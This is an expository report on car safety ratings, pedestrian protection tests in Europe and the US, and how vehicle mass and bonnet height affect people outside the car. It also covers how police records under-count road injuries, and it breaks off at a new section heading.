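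Euro NCAP changed this in 2009 by combining adult protection, child protection, pedestrian protection and driver aids into one star rating. A car had to reach a minimum score in each area, so a low enough pedestrian score now reduced its stars. In 2020, Euro NCAP also began to measure the danger a car posed to people in other cars. It replaced one of its frontal tests with a collision between the test car and a 1,400-kilogram trolley with a crushable front, each moving at 50 km/h. Testers examine how the trolley slowed and how its front deformed, and deduct points if the car would have been especially harmful to a vehicle it struck.

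Once a pedestrian score affects the stars, carmakers also have a reason to game it. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) describes a design trend that followed from the way Euro NCAP locates the corners of a bumper. Testers hold a flat plane at 60 degrees to the car's centreline and mark the point where it touches the bumper. Some manufacturers moulded small "touch points" into the lower bumper, which moved the marked corners inward. On some designs, this left a test area only 40 percent as wide as the vehicle. Campbell's law predicts this kind of corruption, and a pedestrian hit by the untested part of the bumper gets no benefit from the score. For its own test, NHTSA chose a gauge that usually produces a wider test area.

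Euro NCAP introduced another scheme in 2026. The approved plan (Euro NCAP, 2023) groups the tests into four stages of an accident, worth 100 points each: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Crash protection includes 20 points for limiting injury to pedestrians and cyclists struck by the front of the car, and crash avoidance includes 20 for not hitting them in the frontal collision scenarios. A car's weakest stage largely determines its stars, although up to five surplus points can be transferred between neighbouring stages, but not to or from post-crash safety. From 2028, five stars will require 80 points in every stage; until then, the thresholds for safe driving and crash avoidance are lower.

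The plan also requires a car to earn at least 10 of the 20 points for pedestrian and cyclist impacts before it can earn any for avoiding them in the frontal scenarios. Without this rule, a manufacturer might fit good brakes and neglect the shape of the bonnet, which still matters when the brakes don't prevent a collision.

A car that earned none of the 20 pedestrian impact points would also lose the 20 avoidance points, leaving it with at most 80 in each stage. Five stars would be nearly impossible from 2028, because the car would need every remaining point in crash protection and almost every one in crash avoidance. On points alone, though, it could still get four stars with about 70 of the remaining 80 in each stage. The combined rating therefore gives manufacturers a strong reason to avoid failing completely to protect pedestrians if they want five stars, but a weaker one if they are content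 with four.

### The American pedestrian test

In November 2024, NHTSA decided to add a pedestrian test taken mostly from Euro NCAP. The test represents a car hitting a pedestrian from the side at 25 mph. Testers launch adult and child head forms at the bonnet and windscreen, and leg forms at the front edge of the bonnet and at the bumper. Head protection is worth up to 18 points, the upper leg 9 and the lower leg 9. The pass mark is 21.6 points out of 36, or 60 percent. A car with a perfect score for either the head or the legs could therefore pass with only 3.6 points for the other, but would fail with none.

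Manufacturers supply the data. They can submit computer predictions instead of physical results for individual impact points if they also show physical tests supporting the model. NHTSA buys some of the vehicles, tests 10 head impact points on each, and uses any difference from the manufacturer's figures to correct all of that vehicle's head results. It also repeats the leg tests and replaces the manufacturer's scores with its own. These checks should discourage false claims, but NHTSA selects only from vehicles whose makers have submitted data, so a manufacturer that expects a bad result can avoid one by submitting nothing.

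Failing NHTSA's pedestrian test does not lower a car's star rating, so a car can fail and keep five stars. The agency shows the pedestrian result separately on its website and says it will eventually replace pass or fail with a comparative rating. A 2021 infrastructure law requires the agency to include pedestrian and cyclist safety in the overall vehicle rating, but it has not yet done so.

High bumpers caused the sharpest disagreement during the consultation. The lower-leg device has no upper body, so a bumper more than 500 mm from the ground tends to knock it downwards with very little bending, which produces a misleadingly good score. NHTSA decided not to test any part of a bumper above that height and to award no points for it. Several consumer and advocacy groups supported giving no credit. Carmakers and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded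 by car insurers, objected that makers of tall vehicles would have no reason to improve the rest of the front end if they could not pass anyway.

The objection was strong against the original proposal, which gave the lower leg 13.5 points. A vehicle whose whole bumper was too high could have earned at most 22.5 points and would have needed 96 percent of them to pass. NHTSA cut the lower leg's share to 9 points, which raised that vehicle's maximum to 27 points and lowered the share it needed to 80 percent. That is still demanding, but manufacturers of tall pickups might reach it.

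The test covers cyclists less well, because their heads tend to strike a car further up than pedestrians' heads do. Testers measure this position with a tape that runs from the ground under the bumper up over the front of the car. Euro NCAP has extended its test area from 2,100 mm along the tape to 2,500 mm, but NHTSA has kept the shorter limit while it studies how American vehicles hit cyclists. A windscreen frame beyond that limit could be lethal to a cyclist without affecting the score.

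NHTSA planned to start with 2026 models. In April 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers and suppliers, asked for a delay of at least a year. It pointed out that the agency had not published its pedestrian test procedures, so manufacturers risked paying for tests they would have to repeat. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) granted a one-year delay that September. The agency said it also needed the time to update its website, build databases and try out the tests.

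Despite the delay, NHTSA gave early credit for new driver-assistance tests, which it had also announced in 2024. The tests cover lane keeping assistance, blind spot warning, blind spot intervention and pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car when it calculates that the car is about to hit someone. In May 2026, the agency announced that the Tesla Model Y was the first model to pass all four (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*). The credit applies to 2026 Model Ys built on or after 12 November 2025. These results also do not count toward the star ratings, which depend only on how well a vehicle protects people in a crash, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*.

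NHTSA released the first pedestrian protection results on 18 September 2026. According to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed. A yellow box on each vehicle's page shows its status as passed, failed, pending or not submitted. Manufacturers choose which results to submit, so the total is not a pass rate. "Not submitted" may mean that the manufacturer did not run the tests, or that it ran them and disliked the results, so a buyer has reason to be wary of treating it as neutral.

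Carmakers and consumer advocates both dislike pass-or-fail results. A car passes with any score from 21.6 to 36 points and fails with anything lower. The trade group told NHTSA that this gives manufacturers little reason to make gradual improvements. Consumer Reports objected similarly to a proposed test of automatic braking in reverse, because a car that avoided the pedestrian in 19 of 20 set-ups would get the same credit as one that failed all 20. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to include crash avoidance in its star ratings.

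### Whether ratings change what people build and buy

There is a reasonable case for rating occupant protection first. A buyer who pays for a stronger passenger compartment protects herself and her family, whereas a softer bonnet mostly benefits strangers. A rating cannot make anyone buy a safer car, so NHTSA has to rely on what buyers already want. Crashes also killed more occupants than pedestrians. NHTSA reports 26,325 deaths among passenger vehicle occupants in 2021, compared with 7,388 among pedestrians.

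Manufacturers seem to respond to the tests. GAO found that average frontal and side ratings had risen since the tests began, and concluded that the programme had succeeded in encouraging safer vehicles. Better test results do not by themselves prove that fewer people died, because engineers can design for a particular barrier and speed. NHTSA says the programme contributed to a fall in occupant deaths from 32,043 in 2001 to 26,325 in 2021, but so did wider use of seat belts and many other changes. Over the same period, annual pedestrian deaths rose by 51 percent, and nobody could tell from the star ratings whether the design of new vehicles had contributed.

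The agency's best figures are for driver-assistance systems, for which it has long used check marks instead of stars. When it began recommending forward collision warning in 2011, about 6 percent of vehicles had a system that met its criteria. By 2023, according to NHTSA, 92 percent did. For automatic braking before a collision, the share rose from less than 5 percent in 2017 to more than 80 percent of 2023 models. The check marks probably helped, but sensors also became cheaper, and in 2016 twenty carmakers promised NHTSA and IIHS that they would make automatic emergency braking standard.

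The self-interest argument gives a reason to expect a different outcome from NHTSA's pedestrian protection check mark, though the agency sees none. A driver whose car brakes in time avoids injury, a repair bill and perhaps a lawsuit, but gains much less from a bonnet that does less harm to the person it hits. A separate mark for pedestrian protection therefore relies on buyers who care about strangers, or on manufacturers who want a good reputation. A combined rating needs neither, because a buyer who wants five stars for her own sake also creates demand for pedestrian protection. IIHS already uses this approach for braking. SlashGear reports that a car needs the institute's top grade for avoiding pedestrians to get its highest award in 2026.

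A combined score is less precise for a buyer who wants to know only her own risk. Euro NCAP's minimum scores limit this problem, and a programme can publish the separate results alongside the stars.

This assumes that stars affect sales, but the evidence for that is thinner than the evidence about manufacturers. According to GAO, people visited NHTSA's ratings website about 4.3 million times in 2004, but it is unclear how many visits influenced a purchase, since many visitors may have been checking a car they had already chosen. Reuters' *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests* (2026) reports that carmakers covet five-star ratings and that many buyers consider them. This suggests that carmakers expect stars to sell cars, but it doesn't show how many. Safer models also tend to be newer and better in other ways, which could explain their higher sales. A better test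 would track sales of models whose ratings changed while the cars stayed the same, as could have happened when NHTSA toughened its tests for 2011.

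## What larger and heavier cars do to people outside them

A buyer who wants to protect her family can choose a car with a higher star rating or a heavier car. In a collision with another car, the extra weight usually protects her. But some of that protection comes from putting the people in the other car at greater risk, which an occupant-only rating doesn't count.

### How mass divides the change of speed

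How badly a crash injures people depends largely on how much, and how abruptly, their speed changes. Suppose that two cars with masses m₁ and m₂ meet head-on at speeds v₁ and v₂ and stay locked together. Their total momentum, which is mass times velocity, stays the same. If V is the speed of the wreck in the second car's direction, then

m₂v₂ − m₁v₁ = (m₁ + m₂)V

The first car's velocity changes by v₁ + V and the second car's by v₂ − V. Solving for V gives

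Δv₁ = m₂(v₁ + v₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Δv₂ = m₁(v₁ + v₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Each car's change in velocity depends on the mass of the other car, and the two changes add up to the speed at which the cars approached each other. The table applies this to cars each travelling at 50 km/h.

| First car | Second car | First driver's change of speed | Second driver's change of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 kg | 1,200 kg | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
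| 2,400 kg | 1,200 kg | 33 km/h | 67 km/h |
| 2,400 kg | 2,400 kg | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |

The first driver's switch to the heavier car cuts her own change of speed by 17 km/h and adds 17 km/h to the other driver's. Economists call this an arms race, because if he then buys an equally heavy car, each driver's change of speed returns to 50 km/h and both have paid for more steel and fuel.

The drivers' combined risk of injury can also be higher in the middle row than in the other two, because injury risk tends to rise faster than the change in speed. If it rose with the cube of the change in speed, for example, the combined risk would be a third higher in the unequal collision than in either equal one.

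Mass matters much less when a car hits a pedestrian, because any car is much heavier than a person. By the same formula, a 1,200 kg car at 50 km/h would accelerate a 70 kg pedestrian to about 47 km/h, and a 2,400 kg car to about 49 km/h. Tyndall (2024) makes a similar calculation in *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk* and concludes that the shape of a car's front probably matters more than its mass.

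### Bonnet height and blind zones

A car with a low bumper and bonnet hits an adult's legs first, and the body tips onto the bonnet. A high, upright front hits the torso or head and is more likely to push the person down onto the road, where the vehicle may run them over. The outcome depends roughly on whether the front hits above or below the person's centre of gravity, so a car that would tip a tall man onto its bonnet can knock a child to the ground.

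In a June 2026 investigation of vehicle size, The New York Times estimated that 39 percent of vehicles on American roads are now tall enough to knock a man of average height to the pavement, up from 29 percent in 2002. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based group, summarises the investigation in *Two new studies underline road safety risk of ever-larger cars* (2026).

A high bonnet also hides the road immediately in front of it. Suppose a driver's eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground and the front edge of the bonnet is 2 metres ahead of them. If that edge is 1 metre high, the nearest ground the driver can see is about 3.3 metres in front of the car. Raising the edge by 20 centimetres moves that point to 6 metres. The Times used 3D scans to compare real vehicles and found that the blind zone of the Chevrolet Silverado, a popular pickup, had almost doubled in two decades.

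Blind zones affect how often drivers hit people, and bonnet height affects how severe the injuries are. Most researchers have studied only the injuries, because crash records don't include near misses. Their estimates therefore leave out any collisions that a lower bonnet would have prevented.

### What crash records show about weight

Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, used records of every police-reported crash in eight American states, fatal or not, and identified each vehicle's weight from its serial number. An extra 1,000 pounds in the striking vehicle raised the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 47 percent, holding the struck vehicle's weight constant. The journal version (2014) gives a range of 40 to 50 percent. Most collisions kill nobody, so the absolute increase is only about one in a thousand.

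People who buy heavy vehicles might drive more dangerously, so Anderson and Auffhammer checked for this in three ways. When two vehicles of equal weight collided, heavier pairs were no deadlier than lighter ones. The effect of a vehicle's weight on deaths in the other vehicle persisted when they compared vehicles of the same make and model, and when they used only the differences in weight that came from the number of people on board. The last check is imperfect because passengers may change how someone drives, but it would be a coincidence if all three were wrong in the same direction.

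They also found that being hit by a light truck, the American category that covers pickups, SUVs and vans, was more dangerous than its weight alone would explain. In *The "arms race" on American roads*, White (2004) estimated that replacing a million cars with light trucks killed between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists each year. Her working paper put the ratio of lives lost outside light trucks to lives saved inside them at 2.5 to 1, and Tyndall reports a ratio of 4.3 to 1 from the published version. The ratio is uncertain, but both estimates are well above one.

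The trade-off between protecting occupants and protecting people outside the vehicle seems to get worse as vehicles get heavier. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2025) describes an IIHS analysis in which weight beyond about 4,000 pounds added little protection for a vehicle's own occupants. The average American car already weighs about 4,100 pounds. SSTI's *The scramble for larger vehicles is putting more Americans' lives in danger* (2024) repeats an estimate by The Economist that the heaviest 1 percent of SUVs and trucks cause more than a dozen deaths in other vehicles for each life they save. The same thing happened to the agency in the two-attribute example, where each further gain in occupant safety reduced pedestrian safety by more than the one before.

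Anderson and Auffhammer think a lighter fleet might change the total number of deaths in collisions between cars very little, since everyone would have less protection but also pose less danger to others. They see the main waste as the money people spend on larger vehicles to keep up with everyone else's.

### What crash records show about height

Tyndall linked a national sample of American crashes from 2016 to 2021 to a Canadian database of vehicle dimensions. He looked at crashes between one vehicle and one pedestrian and adjusted for the vehicle's speed and other circumstances. An extra 10 centimetres of front-end height was associated with a 22 percent higher risk of the pedestrian dying. He estimated that capping front-end height at 1.25 metres would prevent 509 pedestrian deaths a year.

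The study's weak point is missing data. Tyndall began with 13,783 crashes but had complete information, including an estimated speed, for only 3,375. The pedestrian died in 9.1 percent of those, compared with 6.7 percent of the full sample, probably because police officers fill in more of the form after a death. If officers also filled in more of the form for some types of vehicle than for others, the 22 percent figure could be too high or too low.

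The IIHS study *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity* (Hu, Monfort and Cicchino, 2024) measured vehicles from profile photographs and matched them to 17,897 pedestrian crashes in seven states. IIHS's *Vehicles with higher, more vertical front ends pose greater risk to pedestrians* (2023) reports that pickups, SUVs and vans with bonnets over 40 inches high were about 45 percent more likely to kill the pedestrian than vehicles with sloping bonnets no higher than 30 inches. Among vehicles with bonnets between those heights, blunt fronts were more dangerous than sloping ones.

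IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* describes a smaller study of 202 crashes, in which researchers examined speed and height together. At 27 mph, the average speed of those crashes, a car of median height had a 30 percent chance of seriously injuring the pedestrian, and a median pickup, 13 inches taller at the front, had a 62 percent chance. Deaths followed the same pattern, but there were too few for the difference to be statistically significant.

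Reporters for the Times investigation combined federal crash data from 2016 to 2024 with commercial data on vehicle dimensions. They found that each extra inch of bonnet height raised the odds of death by 2.8 percent, which compounds to about 43 percent over 13 inches. Tyndall's estimate compounds to about 93 percent over the same distance. The two define height differently. *Auswertung der New York Times*, an account of the investigation in the German car magazine auto motor und sport, lists speed, roads, distraction and light as influences that may still be mixed up with the effect of height. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size could be off by a factor of two.

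### How much of the rise in pedestrian deaths this explains

American pedestrian deaths fell during the 1990s and early 2000s, reached a low in 2009 and then climbed. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a report for the Governors Highway Safety Association, gives the federal count as 7,593 in 2022 and 7,080 in 2024. The 2024 figure is still 72 percent higher than in 2009, according to Streetsblog USA's *Safety Last* (2026).

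Jackson and colleagues use state records to project 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, 7 percent fewer than the 7,237 in 2024. State totals run slightly higher than federal ones because some states include deaths on private land or more than 30 days after the crash. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), which draws on NHTSA data, gives 6,529 for 2025. But TRIP's figure for 2020 is 329 lower than the federal count that Jackson and colleagues use, so comparing its 2025 figure with their 2024 figure could exaggerate the improvement. All road deaths fell another 4.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026, but Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026) notes that the early estimate does not count pedestrians separately.

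The Times estimated that 200 to 400 fewer pedestrians would die each year if vehicles had stayed about the same size over the past 25 years. An extract published by the Colorado Department of Transportation puts this at about 10 percent of the recent increase in pedestrian deaths. In earlier work on metropolitan areas, Tyndall estimated that replacing every light truck with a car would have prevented 460 deaths in 2019. These estimates and his figure for a height cap equal between 3 and 8 percent of a year's pedestrian deaths. That is many people, but most of the rise must have other causes.

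The timing is also evidence against vehicle size as the main cause. NBER's *The Effect of Heavy Vehicles on Traffic Safety* (2003) reports that annual sales of heavier vehicles more than tripled between 1980 and 1998, and pedestrian deaths fell for much of that time. Larger vehicles may have slowed the fall, but something else must have changed around 2009.

Advocates of safer streets blame road design. Jackson and colleagues report that 63 percent of pedestrian deaths in 2024, where the road type was known, happened on arterials, the busy through roads that often also have shops and bus stops. Of all pedestrian deaths that year, 62 percent happened where there was no pavement to walk on. These figures show where better roads could save lives, but they alone do not explain the increase. The share of deaths where there was no pavement has hardly changed since 2015, when it was 64 percent.

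Speed is harder to assess. Police recorded speeding in only 8.1 percent of pedestrian deaths in 2024, but that figure leaves out deaths caused by drivers going a legal 45 mph. The 202 crashes suggest that speed and vehicle height each make the other more dangerous, so a single death can have both as causes.

Jackson and colleagues found that the share of recorded pedestrian crashes that were fatal rose from 4 percent in 2015 to 10.1 percent in 2024, and they suggest larger vehicles as one possible reason. But deaths rose by only 29 percent over that period. If both figures are right, the estimated number of pedestrian crashes must have fallen by about half. Either drivers are hitting far fewer people or fewer minor collisions are being recorded, and taller bonnets would not explain either change.

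### Whether ratings made vehicles larger

If occupant-only ratings caused vehicles to grow, they would have contributed to the rise, even if size explains only part of it. A direct effect is unlikely, given how NHTSA calculates its stars. Extra mass earns nothing in the frontal barrier test and a high centre of gravity lowers the rollover rating, so a buyer who looked only at stars would have had some reason to avoid a tall SUV.

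The timing of changes in vehicle weight also fits NHTSA's ratings poorly and fuel prices well. The ratings began in 1978. Anderson and Auffhammer report that the average new vehicle lost more than 800 pounds between 1975 and 1980, as petrol became expensive and fuel-economy rules took effect. It gained weight again once petrol became cheaper in the late 1980s, and was back to its 1975 weight by 2005.

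Fuel-economy rules probably also contributed to the growth in light trucks, because they held them to easier standards than cars. A manufacturer could comply partly by selling more vehicles that qualified as trucks. Streetsblog USA's *Six Reasons Why SUVs and Pick-Ups Are So Deadly* (2024) puts light trucks at 20 percent of production in 1975 and 75 percent now. The rules do not explain why buyers wanted these vehicles, though. Some wanted cargo space or a higher view of the road, although a taller vehicle blocks the view of the driver behind. Others wanted protection from other people's SUVs. *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice* (Li, 2009) examines how this motive adds to demand for light trucks.

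Buyers also pay little of the cost their cars impose on others. Li estimated that a light truck's accidents cause $2,444 of harm to other people over the truck's lifetime, in 2006 dollars. Anderson and Auffhammer point out that a driver is liable only if negligent, and that in 2010 most states required $25,000 or less of insurance for each person injured. They estimated that a petrol tax of $0.97 a gallon would match the cost of the harm. A safety rating that included people outside the car would not make buyers pay that cost.

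Europe offers a rough comparison. Euro NCAP has counted pedestrian protection towards its overall star rating since 2009, but ETSC reports that bonnets on new European cars are still rising by about half a centimetre a year. Including pedestrians in the rating evidently did not stop vehicles from growing, though it may have made a bonnet of a given height less dangerous, an effect that sales and height figures do not measure.

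A five-star rating for occupant protection may have reassured some buyers who were hesitating over a large SUV. Stronger windscreen pillars, which protect occupants when a car rolls over, can also block the driver's view of someone crossing the road. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured how much the ratings added to them. On present evidence, the ratings did not discourage people from buying larger vehicles and probably did little to encourage them.

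Better evidence could change that judgement. Researchers could track the sales of unchanged models after NHTSA re-rated them, and check whether buyers moved between size classes. To isolate the effect of the fuel-economy rules, they could look for models that manufacturers raised just enough to qualify as light trucks. Comparing regions with different petrol prices would help separate the effect of running costs from that of taste. Researchers could also use NHTSA's new pedestrian results to see whether models that fail get lower or softer bonnets at their next redesign, and whether their sales fall in the meantime.

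### Whether protected drivers take more risks

Protecting occupants could harm pedestrians even if cars got no larger or heavier. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who have less to fear from a crash drive faster or less carefully. Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the safety equipment that federal rules required, but Peltzman concluded that changes in drivers' behaviour had cancelled nearly all of this benefit. His figures over time suggested that the rules had saved some occupants while increasing pedestrian deaths and nonfatal crashes, though his comparison between states did not show this.

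Even a partial Peltzman effect can hurt people outside the car. Suppose that a device cuts an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 40 percent and that drivers respond by crashing 20 percent more often. Occupants are still 28 percent less likely to die, because 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, but pedestrians face 20 percent more crashes and get no protection from the device. Drivers would have to crash 67 percent more often to cancel the whole benefit for occupants.

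Later economists mostly found a smaller response than Peltzman had. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) found signs of riskier driving but a considerably larger benefit from the equipment. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American seat belt laws and found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, although by less than NHTSA had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. But Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering (2006) found that air bags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on drivers' collisions or injuries, which they took as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. The size of the response may depend on the device, since drivers can feel antilock brakes working on a wet road but notice nothing from an air bag until a crash.

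A large effect of air bags on pedestrian deaths is also hard to believe, because US pedestrian deaths were falling as air bags spread through the fleet during the 1990s and early 2000s. Other changes during that time could still have hidden a small effect.

Anderson and Auffhammer found that collisions between two heavy cars were no deadlier than collisions between two light ones, which is evidence against the idea that heavy cars make their drivers reckless. But their test covers only what happens once a crash occurs. They cite estimates that light trucks are 13 to 45 percent more likely than cars to be in a collision with another vehicle. Longer stopping distances could explain some of that difference, and careless people may prefer large vehicles. If weight does cause extra collisions, by changing how people drive or by making vehicles slower to stop, then the 47 percent figure understates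 the danger to others. Researchers could test whether heavier vehicles change how people drive by recording the same drivers' speeds and braking before and after they switch to one.

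## Injuries and journeys missing from road safety figures

Most evidence about what heavy and tall vehicles do to other people comes from police crash reports. Police never hear about many injuries, and they misjudge how serious others are. Even a perfect record of injuries would leave out people who have stopped walking because the traffic frightens them.

### From the street to the national total

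NHTSA estimates the number of nonfatal road injuries in the US from a sample of police reports, so an injury can be included in the national total only if an officer writes a report. If a driver turns across a cyclist's path and she falls, breaks her wrist and hits her head, her injuries won't be counted if the two exchange phone numbers and leave. Even if someone calls the police, they may not file a report. Most states set a minimum amount of damage for reporting crashes in which nobody seems to be hurt. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) lists thresholds ranging from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. A crash may fall below the threshold if the cyclist feels fine at first and the only damage is a bent wheel.

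If she had hit a pothole instead, the crash would not have qualified, because it would have involved no motor vehicle. This rule excludes a large share of cycling injuries. York University's *Researchers highlight data gaps in cyclist pedestrians incidents on Toronto streets* (2024) describes a study of hospital data in which about 80 percent of bicycle injuries had no reported connection with a motor vehicle.

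A police officer who reports a crash has to judge how badly each person is hurt, usually without medical training. American police sort people into five categories, from killed to uninjured. Blincoe and colleagues compare these categories with medical assessments of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. About 26 percent of those whom police recorded as uninjured were hurt, while 32 percent of those in the most serious nonfatal category had only minor injuries. The data are from 1982 to 1986, so the percentages may have changed, but they show that police both underestimate and overestimate injuries.

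NHTSA's census of fatal crashes, which recorded 36,355 deaths for 2019, leaves out people who die more than 30 days after a crash. Blincoe and colleagues found another 1,878 deaths that year for which a motor vehicle crash was the underlying cause, including 300 in nursing homes and 437 in hospices. They added only the 145 people who had died during their first hospital stay, and kept the other 1,733 in the count of injured survivors to avoid counting them twice. Some of those 1,733 had probably crashed in earlier years. Including all 1,878 deaths would have raised the census figure by about 5 percent.

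Road crashes can also cause disabilities that nobody notices on the day. Transportation for America's *If safety is our top priority, we actually need to measure it* points out that people hit while walking or cycling often realise how badly they are hurt only after the adrenaline subsides. A pedestrian who goes to hospital the next morning may still be listed as uninjured in the police report, and the injury count will not change if she later loses her job because of a concussion. NHTSA's cost estimates allow for lasting disability by applying average losses to each type of injury, but the count treats a wrist injury the same way whether or not it heals.

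### Crashes that nobody reports

Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 14.2 million crashes happened on American roads in 2019 and that police recorded fewer than half of them. The share missing from police records falls steeply as injuries become more serious.

| Outcome | In police records | Not in police records | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with damage only | 4,390,169 | 6,503,550 | 59.7% |
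| People with minor injuries | 2,561,954 | 1,313,311 | 33.9% |
| People with moderate injuries | 310,848 | 116,271 | 27.2% |
| People with serious injuries | 132,222 | 8,945 | 6.3% |
| People with severe or critical injuries | 26,472 | 0 | 0% |
| Deaths | 36,500 | 0 | 0% |

Because most of the missing crashes are minor, they account for only 19 percent of the economic cost. Evaluators can mostly trust the official figures for the number of deaths, but not for the number of crashes.

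These estimates depend heavily on a telephone survey that NHTSA completed in 2010. The survey covered 2,299 crashes, of which 697 were unreported (about 30 percent after weighting). Blincoe and colleagues also used insurance claims, which showed far more damaged vehicles than the survey did.

The survey is too small to measure the worst injuries reliably, so the zero in the table is closer to an assumption than a finding. By the 2019 estimates, 2,299 crashes would include only about four people with severe or critical injuries, and people in intensive care are unlikely to answer a phone survey.

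The estimates also cannot show whether reporting has got worse. In *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2010 (Revised)*, Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2015) put the unreported share of injuries at 24 percent, compared with 32 percent in the later edition. The later edition uses the same survey but multiplies the unreported injuries by 1.51 to include other people hurt in the respondent's vehicle, whom the earlier edition left out.

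*Underreported crashes are a barrier to making streets safer for cyclists* (Jain, 2021) describes how Charlotte Jackson, a data scientist and safety advocate in Washington, D.C., listened to six weeks of emergency calls on a police scanner. Jackson found that almost one in three car crashes involving a cyclist or pedestrian went unreported. The true share could be higher, because a scanner picks up only crashes that somebody called about.

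### Matching police and hospital records

Hospitals treat many people who never speak to the police. Researchers can look for the same person in police and hospital records, a method called record linkage. Soltani, Schwarcz and colleagues (2022) did this for San Francisco from 2013 to 2015 in *What is counted counts*. Their software compared dates of birth, the sound of names, sex, mode of travel, dates and streets, and estimated how likely two records were to describe the same person. Of the 17,211 injuries they found, only 4,415 appeared in both the police records and those of the city's main trauma hospital.

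The software found a police record for 61 percent of the injured pedestrians in the hospital data, 54 percent of the motorcyclists, 38 percent of the people in vehicles and 34 percent of the cyclists. Police may have recorded some of the others, because Soltani and colleagues left out reports made at a police station after the event and had no records from the California Highway Patrol, which handles freeway crashes. Missing freeway crashes would mainly lower the figure for people in vehicles, so the results do not show that police are better at recording injured pedestrians than injured drivers. Some of the cyclists had crashed with no motor vehicle nearby.

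The figure for critical injuries is harder to dismiss. The hospital is the city's only top-level trauma centre, where ambulances take the most badly hurt people. Of its 367 critically injured patients, 90 did not appear in the police data. Some of the 90 were probably in the files of the Highway Patrol, which recorded 735 severe and fatal injuries on the city's freeways during those years. San Francisco's definition of a critical injury is also a little broader than NHTSA's. Even so, NHTSA's figure of zero is hard to believe given this result.

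*Evaluating Research on Data Linkage to Assess Underreporting of Pedestrian and Bicyclist* reviews ten other linkage studies, whose results vary widely. Six calculated the share of hospital cases with a police match, which ranged from 44 to 75 percent for pedestrians and from 7 to 46 percent for cyclists. Few of the ten estimated their own error. A misspelled name can make a reported injury look unreported, so some of the gap may come from the matching. The Toronto researchers compared totals instead of linking records, and police counts of injured pedestrians equalled 54 percent of emergency department visits, according to York University. The evidence supports the claim that police miss many injured pedestrians and an even larger share of injured cyclists, but it does not support a single correction factor for every city. Where two lists overlap, statisticians can also estimate how many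 injuries are missing from both.

Police reports miss some kinds of injuries more often than others. Agran, Castillo and Winn (1990) compared police reports with hospital data on children hurt by moving vehicles in Orange County, California. Police had missed at least 20 percent of the injured pedestrians, and the gaps involved children under five, places off the public road and reversing vehicles. A toddler hit by a car reversing in a driveway fits all three descriptions, so if taller vehicles make such collisions more common, researchers who use only police reports will underestimate the harm.

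In San Francisco, patients without a police report were more often Hispanic or Black than people who appeared only in police reports. Soltani and colleagues suggest that mistrust of the police is one reason. The city uses a map of severe and fatal injuries to choose which streets to rebuild, so the missing reports affect where it spends money. Adding hospital cases improved the map, but only 18 percent of the patients without a police match had a known crash location.

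Under-reporting distorts a trend only when its rate changes. If police recorded 60 percent of pedestrian injuries one year and 45 percent some years later, the count would fall by a quarter even if the number of injuries stayed the same. This might explain part of the fall in recorded pedestrian crashes since 2015, a period when deaths were rising. AAA Foundation's *Pedestrian Injuries* proposes a study of whether under-reporting has grown. Changes in method can also distort a trend. NHTSA's injury count jumped in 2016 because the agency adopted a more accurate sampling system, and Blincoe and colleagues warn against mistaking this for a rise in injuries.

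### Miles, trips, hours or residents

The choice of exposure measure can reverse a ranking of risks, as these figures for an invented town of 100,000 people show.

| | Walking | Cycling | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles travelled | 6 million | 3 million | 300 million |
| Trips | 10 million | 1 million | 50 million |
| Hours | 2 million | 0.3 million | 10 million |
| Serious injuries | 24 | 9 | 60 |
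| Injuries per million miles | 4 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Injuries per million trips | 2.4 | 9 | 1.2 |
| Injuries per million hours | 12 | 30 | 6 |
| Injuries per 100,000 residents | 24 | 9 | 60 |

Walking is more dangerous than cycling per mile but less than half as dangerous per hour, because a cyclist covers more than three times as many miles in an hour. Driving is the safest of the three per mile, per trip and per hour, but the most dangerous per resident, because people in the town drive so much.

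The right denominator depends on the decision. Someone who has to reach an office two miles away should compare risks per mile. Risk per hour is more useful to someone deciding how to spend a free afternoon. Risk per trip makes sense when the destination can change, since a person without a car may use the corner shop instead of a distant supermarket. A hospital planning its beds needs the number of injuries per resident.

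None of these rates shows who caused an injury. The table counts each injury under the injured person's mode of travel, so if drivers injured 20 of the 24 walkers, those injuries still raise the rate for walking. A town could cite the table to advise people to drive instead of walk, and the extra traffic would make walking more dangerous.

### A street that people stop using

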